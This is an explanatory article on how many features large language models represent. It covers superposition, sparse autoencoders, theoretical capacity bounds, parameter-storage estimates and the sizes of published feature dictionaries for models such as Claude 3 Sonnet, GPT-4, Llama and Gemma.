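# Estimates of how many features large language models represent

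## What is being counted, and why might features outnumber dimensions?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. The text passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds one list of numbers for every token. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work inside, search these lists for the properties of the text that the prediction depends on, such as its language, its subject, or whether a quotation is still open. The lists look too short to represent all of these properties separately. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) contrasts the few thousand dimensions (numbers per list) at each layer with the millions of distinct concepts that a model seems to represent. Researchers have not agreed on a total for those concepts, partly because they have been counting different things.

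### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Its length, d, is the number of dimensions of the layer.

In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, researchers mostly count features in the residual stream, which is a running sum. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put its size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. They also gave a reason to expect crowding. One feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, about 100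 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has.

Layers read from and write to the residual stream only through linear maps, so rotating the whole space and adjusting those maps to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

### The linear picture

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the model represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three more precise definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude any that a model has discovered but people have not. They tentatively chose the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network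 would reliably devote a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

Most counting work adds a more specific assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Each feature has a direction of its own in activation space, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

x = Σ zᵢaᵢ, with i running from 1 to M

Here x is the activation, aᵢ is the direction of feature i (a vector of length d), zᵢ is the feature's value on this input, and M is the number of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate this linear picture with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". We should be able to learn from its vector that the text is about tennis, that it names Djokovic, that it names Nadal, that the match was a final, that it was in England and that the win was decisive.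 The features for these facts have values above zero, and nearly all the others are zero. The linear picture depends on k, the number of features active on one token, being small.

The equation describes how the activation is built from the features' values, but it does not guarantee that those values can be recovered. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, which is the equation above, from linear accessibility, which requires that for each feature, some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates gives the feature's value to within a small error.

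The difference starts to matter when M is larger than d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Add more and some must overlap, so that a measurement along one direction picks up part of another feature, an effect called interference. Levine's illustration puts five features in a plane, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, measuring along the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, because neighbours sit 72 degrees apart and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. An error of that size is tolerable if few features are active at once. Superposition is the name for this arrangement: more recoverable features than dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. (How many features a layer of realistic size could hold this way is a question for theory, and the answer depends heavily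 on how the features are to be read.)

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, illustrates most of the issues. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through it in full. The features, z₁ and z₂, are each either 0 or 1, and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. The layer stores both in a single number h. If the first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, then h = z₁ − z₂.

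If neither feature is active, h is 0. If only the first is active, h is 1, and if only the second is, h is −1. A decoder can estimate the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Both estimates are exact in all three cases. The code fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and h is 0, so the decoder estimates that neither is active.

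That happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the share of the variance that the decoder recovers, R², is 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)), or 1 − p/(1 − p). R² is 0.89 for features active on one token in ten and 0.99 for features active on one token in a hundred, and it approaches 1 as features become rarer.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, does much worse. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between the feature and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is one half for any p. Half of the variation in h comes from the other feature, and a decoder without the ReLU can't filter it out. By any reasonably strict standard of accuracy, then, the ReLU decoder recovers both features from this one dimension, while the linear decoder recovers neither. A low score from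 a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

Rarity also explains why sharing a dimension can reduce error. If the dimension represents only one feature and the estimate for the other is always 0, the expected squared error is p. If both features share the dimension, the expected squared error is 2p², which is lower whenever p is below one half.

Small networks learn such codes through ordinary training. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors trained a ReLU network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. These features were synthetic and independent, unlike the features of real text. *From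 Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) qualifies the standard account by showing that overlaps between correlated features can help with reconstruction instead of acting as noise. Even a linear decoder can then recover features in superposition, so the cap of one half applies to the independent case.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Experimenters know the features in the toy networks because they invented them. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers have to infer both the directions and the values from activations alone. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. The units are called latents, and the full set of latents with their directions is called a dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses the following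 version.

1. The encoder takes an activation x, subtracts a learned offset b, and multiplies by a matrix W with n rows. This gives n numbers, one for each latent, and n is normally much larger than d.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of them to zero. TopK, the rule Gao and colleagues favour, keeps the k largest. The older rule applies a ReLU and adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent values, which has the side effect of shrinking every active value towards zero.
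3. The decoder multiplies each surviving value by a direction that belongs to that latent, then adds up the results and the offset to give the reconstruction x̂.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, which under TopK is simply the squared distance between x and x̂.

The whole device consists of two equations, u = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Vu + b, where u is the list of latent values and V is the matrix of latent directions.

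Apart from the offset, the decoder has the same form as the linear picture, so each latent can be treated as a candidate feature. It may not be one of the model's own features, because the loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction and does not depend on what those features are. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, but would reveal no structure.

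*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder rather than a stronger algorithm for recovering features, partly because a stronger one might find features that the model itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers, so the features it finds are more likely to be ones the model can use.

Four numbers describe a finished dictionary. The first is its width n, the number of latents, which is set by whoever trains the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. The second is L0, the average number of latents active on a token, used as a stand-in for k, the number of active features, which nobody can observe directly. The third is the number of dead latents, which never or almost never activate. A latent usually counts as dead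 if it doesn't activate over 10 million tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 65% of the latents in its widest dictionary were dead by that test. The fourth is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than guessing the average.

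Papers in this field use the same letters for different quantities. Here, d is always the number of dimensions, M the number of features, n the number of latents and k the active count. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses n for features, Levine's survey uses it for dimensions, and work on computation uses it for neurons, while Shi and colleagues use d for the number of features. Terms also differ between papers. Templeton and colleagues call their latents "features", so their totals are counts of latents as defined here.

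### Five meanings of "number of features"

Shi and colleagues reviewed fifty open questions from earlier work and gave each a verdict. They marked "How many features does a model have?" as "reformulated", rather than answered or open, because they think it must be split into four questions before anyone can answer it: how many features a layer can represent, how many can be read back jointly, how many the network can compute, and how wide a dictionary is, which is a training choice. A dictionary's width also has to be distinguished from its number of live latents, since some latents may be dead.

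The distinction between representing features and computing with them comes from Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Later layers of a network must produce new features from those stored in a middle layer, for instance by detecting that two of them are present together. Adler and Shavit proved that, for broad families of such tasks, this takes far more neurons than storing the features does.

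A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a layer has four dimensions, and each holds two independent features, one at +1 and one at −1. The six features in the first three dimensions are each active on one token in a hundred, and the two in the fourth are each active on half of all tokens. The next layer has three neurons, each of which can detect one combination of features, such as "tennis" together with "in French". Someone trains a sparse autoencoder with 16 latents on the four-dimensional layer, and five of the latents are dead.

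| What is counted | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directions represented | 8 | Two in each of four dimensions |
| Features that one ReLU decoder reads back with R² of at least 0.95 | 6 | The common pair cancels on a quarter of tokens |
| Features that one linear decoder reads back to the same standard | 0 | R² is one half for every feature |
| Features the next layer can compute | 3 | One combination per neuron |
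| Live latents | 11 | 16 latents less 5 dead ones |
| Dictionary width | 16 | The trainer's choice |

All six answers are correct. Whether the layer is in superposition depends on the two rows about decoders. A count of six recoverable features in four dimensions qualifies as superposition, while a count of zero does not. The width doesn't affect this, because the same person could have trained 16 latents on a layer that stored four features at right angles. The 11 live latents don't correspond to 11 features either, because several latents can split one feature.

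Every row for the invented layer follows from its description. For a trained language model, researchers can read only the last two rows directly, and those describe the dictionary. They have to infer the others from theorems about what a layer of a given size could hold or from how dictionaries behave as they get larger.

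## How many features could one layer hold?

Theorems about idealised layers give very different answers. For a layer of 4,096 dimensions with 50 features active at a time, the strictest theorem guarantees room for no more than 4,096 features, while the most generous formula gives about 10³⁷. Most of the spread comes from what each theorem requires. Fitting directions into a space is much easier than reading feature values back from them, and computing the features is harder still.

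### Fitting directions into the space

Tolerating a small overlap raises the limit from d directions to a number that grows exponentially with d. The standard argument, which Garg and colleagues use, relies on random vectors. Build M vectors of d coordinates each, and set every coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip. Each vector has length 1, and the overlap between two of them (the cosine of the angle between them) is an average of d coin flips, so it is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such averages stray, puts the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ at no more than 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are about M²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most M²exp(−dμ²/2). As long as that is below 1, some set of coin flips keeps every overlap below μ. M can therefore be as large as

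M = exp(dμ²/4).

Meta's open model Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096 dimensions, which leaves room for about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions at a tolerance of 0.2. Halving the tolerance to 0.1 reduces that number to its fourth root, about 28,000.

Even if a layer has room for many feature directions, their sum may not show which features are active. Shi and colleagues give an example of three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If all three are active at equal strength, the directions add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which none is active. Small overlaps also cause errors when many features are active. If 50 features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps an inactive one by 0.1 with the same sign, a measurement along the inactive feature's direction gives 5 instead of 0.

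The feature directions also don't have to be nearly orthogonal to each other. Only the overlap between one feature's direction and the other features' probes (the vectors that read features out) has to be small. Garg and colleagues start from a nearly orthogonal set, then add a large multiple of one extra vector to every feature direction and a large multiple of a second extra vector to every probe. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, and so do all the probes. The readout still works because the two extra vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other.

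### Reading every combination

Garg and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest d at which a decoder recovers all M feature values to within an error ε, for every input with at most k active features. This minimum d depends on the decoder.

For nonlinear decoders, the answer comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Exact recovery is possible with d of order k log(M/k). The decoder finds the list of feature values that would produce the observed activation and has the smallest sum of absolute values. A rough counting argument explains the formula. There are on the order of (M/k)ᵏ ways to choose k features out of M, so specifying one choice takes around k log(M/k) bits, and d numbers of fixed precision hold a number of bits proportional to d.

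A linear decoder, with one fixed probe per feature, needs a far larger d. Garg and colleagues proved that a d of order k² log M is enough, and that every arrangement needs a d of at least order (k²/log k) log(M/k).

The first proof uses the random vectors above as both feature directions and probes. If every overlap is below ε/k, k active features together disturb any measurement by less than ε. To keep overlaps below μ, the number of dimensions has to grow as 1/μ², and setting μ = ε/k gives the factor k².

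The second proof shows by contradiction that no choice of directions and probes works if d is too small.

1. Write the overlap between every probe and every feature direction into a matrix with M rows and M columns. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, since each probe must detect its own feature. Its rank is at most d, because all the vectors have only d coordinates.
2. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must therefore exceed ε/k. The same holds for any large enough block of the matrix, so every group of M/(4k + 1) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
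3. Draw a graph with the features as points and a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every group of that size contains one. There are enough lines here that some probe must pick up at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those 2k features disturb the probe with the same sign. Activate these k features and leave the probe's own feature off. The probe now gives a value beyond ε, which contradicts the assumption that it works for every combination.

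The requirement grows the same way when each probe also has an offset and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for that case, provided the decoder must classify every combination of features correctly. (The ReLU decoder for two features in one dimension does not meet this condition, because it fails whenever both features are active.) The encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder has this form, so the limit applies to it too.

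### The worst case at 4,096 dimensions

Suppose every active feature has value 1 and the readout only has to distinguish 1 from 0, so ε = 0.5. The simple guarantee then requires overlaps below 0.5/k. At k = 5 the limit is 0.1, and the random-vector formula gives exp(10.24), or about 28,000 features, nearly seven per dimension. At k = 10 the limit is 0.05, and the formula gives exp(2.56), or about 13 features.

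The layer can hold 4,096 features at right angles with no interference, so thirteen is not an upper limit. The low figure means that the proof gives no useful guarantee once ten features are active. Sparse autoencoders for language models commonly have tens of active latents per token or more, so the guarantee fails well below realistic values of k.

At k = 50 the guarantee requires overlaps below 0.01, which no arrangement of more than about 6,900 vectors can achieve. This follows from the Welch bound of 1974, which Shi and colleagues cite. Under that bound, some pair among M unit vectors must overlap by at least √((M − d)/(d(M − 1))), which approaches 1/√d for large M, or 1/64 (about 0.016) here. The limit applies only to the method that adds up worst-case overlaps and uses the same vectors as directions and probes. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues covers all linear readouts, but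 it contains an unspecified constant, and at k = 50 and ε = 0.5 it applies only if M is above 2.5 million.

The compressed-sensing formula, d = Ck ln(M/k), gives an estimate at the other extreme. Solving for M gives M = k exp(d/(Ck)), which is about 2 × 10³⁷ features when k = 50 and C = 1. That figure is so large mostly because C is set to 1. The theorem does not fix C, and raising it to 4 lowers the estimate to about 4 × 10¹⁰, while raising it to 10 lowers the estimate to about 180,000.

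### Most inputs instead of all inputs

The worst case includes inputs on which all 50 active features shift the same probe's reading the same way. This almost never happens when the features' directions are random, because the overlaps differ in sign and largely cancel.

A single overlap between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 1/64. The sum of 50 independent overlaps has a standard deviation of √50/64, or about 0.11. If a readout marks a feature as active when the measurement along its direction exceeds 0.5, an inactive feature causes a false alarm only when the interference is more than 4.5 standard deviations above zero. Under a normal distribution, the probability of this is about 3 in a million. At M = 17 million, a token therefore produces about 50 false alarms, as many as there are active features. The readout misses an active feature only about once in 8,000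 tokens.

Half of all detections are wrong at that point, which is a generous standard. Allowing only one false alarm per token reduces the count to about 330,000 features, and allowing only one per hundred tokens reduces it to about 3,300, which is fewer than the number of dimensions in the layer.

The same calculation shows that, apart from a slowly varying factor, the threshold readout reaches M = k exp(d/(8k)), which is the compressed-sensing formula with C = 8. A one-step readout can therefore scale in the same way as the nonlinear decoder if it is allowed to fail on unusual combinations. The extra factor of k in the k² comes from requiring the readout to work on every combination.

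Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this idea into a theorem. It fixes a set of k active features first and then draws the directions at random. In the absence of noise, every one of the M measurements is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ).

With ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 10²⁰ features at k = 10 but only about 140 at k = 50. The number drops so sharply partly because a single error among M measurements counts as a failure. Hoeffding's inequality also overestimates the tail probabilities, but using the normal approximation instead raises the figure at k = 50 only to about 1,700. Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings and found that this approximation closely matches the observed failure rate when failures are rare.

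| Requirement at d = 4,096 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of every combination, random-vector proof | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| No error in any measurement, 99% of the time (Vompa) | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 140 | below 1 |
| Threshold readout, false alarms equal to true activations | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
| Compressed sensing, C = 4 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| Compressed sensing, C = 1 | 8 × 10¹⁷⁸ | 2 × 10³⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |

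Entries below 4,096 provide no guarantee, for the reason given above. The entries in the k = 50 column vary enormously by method. They also vary enormously with k, and the threshold readout's entry falls by a factor of more than 100 when k doubles from 50 to 100. Calculating a theoretical capacity for a real layer therefore requires a good estimate of how many features are active on a token.

The probabilistic figures also depend on the assumptions that features are independent, equally strong and random in direction. In real text, features such as "Christmas" and "December" occur together, and a threshold that detects strong activations can miss weak ones. A trained model might use better directions than random ones, or its later layers might decode features in several steps. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative nonlinear decoding. A model that does this could use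 features that a one-step sparse autoencoder cannot read.

Some evidence suggests that training finds codes with the favourable scaling. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy ReLU network from *Toy Models of Superposition* on 10,000 synthetic features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length. As the width grew, the second group shrank and then disappeared. This critical width grew in proportion to k log(M/k), with a constant of order 1, which matches the scaling in compressed sensing. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. These features were independent, though, and when Guo and colleagues made some more common than others, as in real text, the network needed to be wider to represent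 them all.

### A capacity estimate from token embeddings

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried to measure the tolerance for overlap instead of assuming it. A model's embedding matrix has one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and each vector has as many dimensions as the residual stream. Guha computed the overlap between every pair of these vectors and used the mean plus two standard deviations as the tolerance. For Llama 2 7B, this was 0.0645.

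Putting 0.0645 into a standard packing formula gives about 8 directions, and a version that Guha fitted to random vectors gives 277, both far fewer than the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Guha concluded that training packs directions far more tightly than chance does. To find a formula for optimised packings, Guha adjusted sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors by gradient descent to make their largest overlap as small as possible, then fitted curves to the results. Guha's preferred curve, which has four fitted constants, gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B.

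The estimate of 40 million is unreliable. Guha also reports a simpler curve with one constant, M = d exp(dμ²/1.293), which fits the same data almost as well. At μ = 0.0645 it gives about 2.2 billion, more than fifty times as many. Both estimates are extrapolations, and even 40 million is over a thousand times larger than the largest set of vectors that Guha optimised.

A more basic problem is that the packing formulas concern the largest overlap among all pairs, while the measured tolerance is the mean plus two standard deviations, which a few per cent of pairs typically exceed. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this value is about 0.031 whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion, so it cannot bound their number. Guha's curves would give a capacity of roughly 90,000 for a space that contained a trillion such vectors. By the same measure, Llama 2's embeddings overlap more than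 random vectors do, at 0.0645, so its 32,000 tokens are not evidence of unusually tight packing.

Guha acknowledges that the threshold is a heuristic, that embeddings may not reflect the geometry of features, and that the absolute values are unreliable. Guha recommends the measure mainly for comparing models. The earlier problem affects those comparisons too, since near-orthogonality is neither necessary nor sufficient for reading features back.

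### Computing the features

The limits so far concern features already in the activation, each of which some earlier layer had to compute. Adler and Shavit studied networks whose inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and whose output features are each the logical AND of two input features. They proved that a layer of width d can compute at most order d²/log d such features. With a base-2 logarithm and a constant of 1, that is about 1.4 million for d = 4,096, and about 19 million for the 16,384 neurons of a feed-forward layer four times as wide.

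The proof counts parameter settings. M different outputs can appear in M! orders. If one architecture must be able to produce any of these orders, each order needs its own parameter setting, and almost all of these settings must be at least log₂(M!) bits long, which is roughly M log₂ M. A few d-by-d weight matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry hold only on the order of d² bits, so M log₂ M can be at most of that order. This limit still holds if the network is allowed errors on a fixed share of a suitable set of inputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, but only for inputs with at most two active features. With v active features, the required network size grows by a factor containing 2ᵛ, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 active features.

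The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute many different functions, but a layer built for one particular function can be much narrower. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues in which one linear readout recovers all pairwise ANDs of M sparse features from a layer whose width grows only as √M, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about M²/2 outputs, far more than d²/log d. This does not contradict Adler and Shavit's bound, because the outputs are fixed in advance and no parameters are needed to select them.

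Training has to select which features a language model computes, so it seems reasonable that each feature requires some parameters. It is less clear that each one needs log₂ M bits. The logarithm comes from the ordering of the outputs, and when only the set of outputs matters and some errors are acceptable, the requirement that Adler and Shavit could prove drops to order M bits in total. They also sketched a way to extend the argument to language models by training the same architecture on differently shuffled copies of a text and showing that the resulting functions differ. They did not prove that the functions would differ.

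The post *Circuits in superposition* also ties capacity to the number of parameters instead of neurons. It describes a way to compress many small networks into one large network, provided only a few of the small ones run on any input. The number of small networks that fit grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the large network.

### How much the parameters can store

If storing features takes up parameter bits, then a model's storage capacity limits how many it can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that capacity by training small transformers on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount it has memorised is the strings' known information content minus the bits needed to encode them using the model's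 predictions. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, this amount grew until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

A model with 8 billion parameters would then store about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits. Setting M log₂ M equal to that number gives about 0.96 billion features.

Other storage measurements give lower estimates. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, the estimate is about 0.55 billion features. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter on a task with random labels, which would mean about 0.23 billion features.

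These differences matter less than the theoretical unknowns. "Order M log M" leaves out a constant, and if the true requirement were ten times larger or smaller, the estimate would be about 0.1 billion or 9 billion. If a feature required one bit instead of log₂ M bits, it would be 29 billion. The calculation also extrapolates a long way, since the largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities has under 7 million parameters. And it assumes that all the capacity goes to selecting features, leaving none for memorised facts or anything else the model does.

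The estimate of a billion is also for the whole model. Spread evenly over 32 layers, the same parameters would be enough for about 36 million new features per layer. The residual stream accumulates the output of all earlier layers, so a late layer could in principle carry many more features than it computes, as long as later layers can still read them.

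## How many features have dictionaries extracted so far?

The two widest dictionaries with published figures finished training with about 12 million and 15 million live latents, each on a single layer of a large commercial model. Those totals are below the 36 million new features per layer that the storage estimate allowed. Most other dictionaries have between a few thousand latents and a million. (A live latent is only a candidate feature, so none of these figures is a count of M.)

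### The record

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the 512 feed-forward neurons of a one-layer transformer. A year later Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained three far larger dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network.

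Later releases cover open models, usually at every layer and with narrower dictionaries. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) contains 256 dictionaries trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google's *Gemma Scope* covers the Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Since 2024, nobody seems to have published a dictionary wider than the one for Sonnet, which has 34 million latents, though laboratories may have trained wider ones without describing them.

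Since 2025 researchers have also trained cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder uses a few active latents to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. In the cross-layer version, each latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training these transcoders, gives results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

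| Model and site | d | Width n | Live latents | L0 | Variance explained | Live latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, feed-forward neurons | 512 | 4,096 | 3,928 | — | — | 7.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | not public | 1,048,576 | 1.0 million | under 300 | at least 65% | 34–125 (d assumed) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | not public | 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | under 300 | at least 65% | 91–333 (d assumed) |
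| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | not public | 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | under 300 | at least 65% | 390–1,430 (d assumed) |
| GPT-4, late layer | not public | 16 million | 15 million | — | — | — |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, each layer | 4,096 | 131,072 | about 118,000 | 50 | 64–76% | 29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 2,304 | 65,536 | — | — | — | at most 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B, three layers | 3,584 | 1,048,576 | — | — | — | at most 293 |
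| Gemma 3, five sizes, four layers each | varies | 1 million | — | 10–150 | — | — |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, each layer | 2,048 | 131,072 | nearly all | 100 | — | about 64 |
| GPT-2, cross-layer transcoder | 768 | 24,576 | — | 10 | 75% | at most 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer transcoder | 2,048 | 65,536 | — | 22.5 | 75% | at most 32 |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B, cross-layer transcoder | varies | 512K | — | 50 or 150 | — | — |

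A dash means there is no comparable figure. "At most" marks a ratio calculated from the dictionary's width because the number of live latents is missing. The dimension of Gemma 2 2B comes from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

The column for variance explained mixes two measures. *Llama Scope* divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation instead of by the variance. The squared length is larger unless the average activation is zero, so the scores for Llama 3.1 8B are probably somewhat inflated.

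### Dead latents

Width overstates the number of extracted features most in the largest dictionaries, because a larger share of their latents are dead. About 2% of latents were dead in Sonnet's 1-million dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The 34-million dictionary had about 29 million more latents than the 4-million one, but only about 9 million more live ones.

A latent that outputs zero on every token has no effect on the reconstruction, so the ordinary training loss gives no signal for adjusting it, and it tends to stay dead. Bricken and colleagues addressed this by resampling latents at four points in training. Each time, they found the latents that had output only zeros for the previous 12,500 steps and reset each one to point along an activation that the dictionary was reconstructing badly.

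Gao and colleagues used two other methods:

1. They started training with each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction.
2. They added a second loss. It takes the error left over by the main reconstruction and trains a few hundred of the dead latents to rebuild it, which gives them a signal again. This raises the cost of training by about 10%.

With both methods, only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. That dictionary has half as many latents as Sonnet's largest, but more live ones.

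Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2 million latents, with 32 active per token, on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 768 dimensions. Without either method of preventing dead latents, up to 90% of the latents died, which would leave about 200,000 live ones, or 260 per dimension. They report that the second loss removes almost all dead latents by the end of training. If it did so here, the ratio would be close to 2,600 per dimension. The training method alone could therefore change the ratio tenfold for the same model and dictionary width.

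The number of live latents also depends on how many tokens are used to test for dead ones. *Llama Scope* used 100,000 instead of the usual 10 million. It treated about 10% inactive latents as satisfactory and expected more in wider dictionaries. (The 118,000 live latents in the table assume exactly 10%.) A latent that activates on one token in a million has a 90% chance of staying inactive over 100,000 tokens, but will almost certainly activate within 10 million. So some of the latents it counted as inactive probably work but activate rarely. Even the 10-million-token test would usually miss a latent that activates once in 100 million tokens.

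Some latents, however, pass the test but add nothing. In the one-layer model's dictionary, 168 latents never activated over 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. Bricken and colleagues found almost no interpretable latents in such rarely active groups, and concluded that these groups were artefacts of training the autoencoder. Excluding both sets leaves 3,636 latents, or 7.1 per neuron.

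Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, found a more extreme case in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their own results. None of his latents were dead, but more than half activated very rarely, and nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the rare latents activated together. A count of live latents would include all these near-copies.

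The true ratios for cross-layer transcoders are probably below the table's maximum of 32. In *CLT-Forge*, the number of dead latents in the GPT-2 transcoder grew as the sparsity penalty increased during training.

### The missing dimension of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size, so nobody outside the company can calculate its ratio of latents to dimensions. The published ratios, about 83, 333 and 2,833 for the three dictionaries, come from an online commenter who assumed that Sonnet has the same architecture as GPT-3, with about 12,000 dimensions. The commenter counted all latents, including dead ones. Counting only live latents under the same assumption gives about 86, 227 and 980, so dead latents account for nearly two-thirds of the largest published ratio.

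Another commenter doubted the assumption and guessed that Sonnet was closer in size to Llama 70B, which has about 8,200 dimensions. That would raise the largest live ratio to about 1,430. The first commenter also estimated a rough upper limit of 30,000 dimensions, which would lower the ratio to about 390. The ranges in the table run between these two guesses, so they are just as uncertain.

However, there is also evidence from models other than Sonnet that latents outnumber dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 29 live latents per dimension, and *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its dictionaries, the widest of which have 64 latents per dimension.

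Even when d is known, the number of latents per dimension depends on which dimensions are counted. The one-layer model has 512 neurons, which write to a residual stream with 128 dimensions. Its 3,636 latents come to about 7 per neuron, or 28 per residual stream dimension.

### One layer or the whole model

Some of the largest totals in the literature are sums across many layers. *Llama Scope* has "millions of features" in its full title, but its widest single dictionary has 131,072 latents. It includes dictionaries of two widths at each of four sites in 32 layers, for a total of 256 dictionaries and about 21 million latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries for Qwen3 1.7B with at most about 65,000 latents each, or 32 per dimension. Three sites in each of 28 layers bring the total to about 5.5 million.

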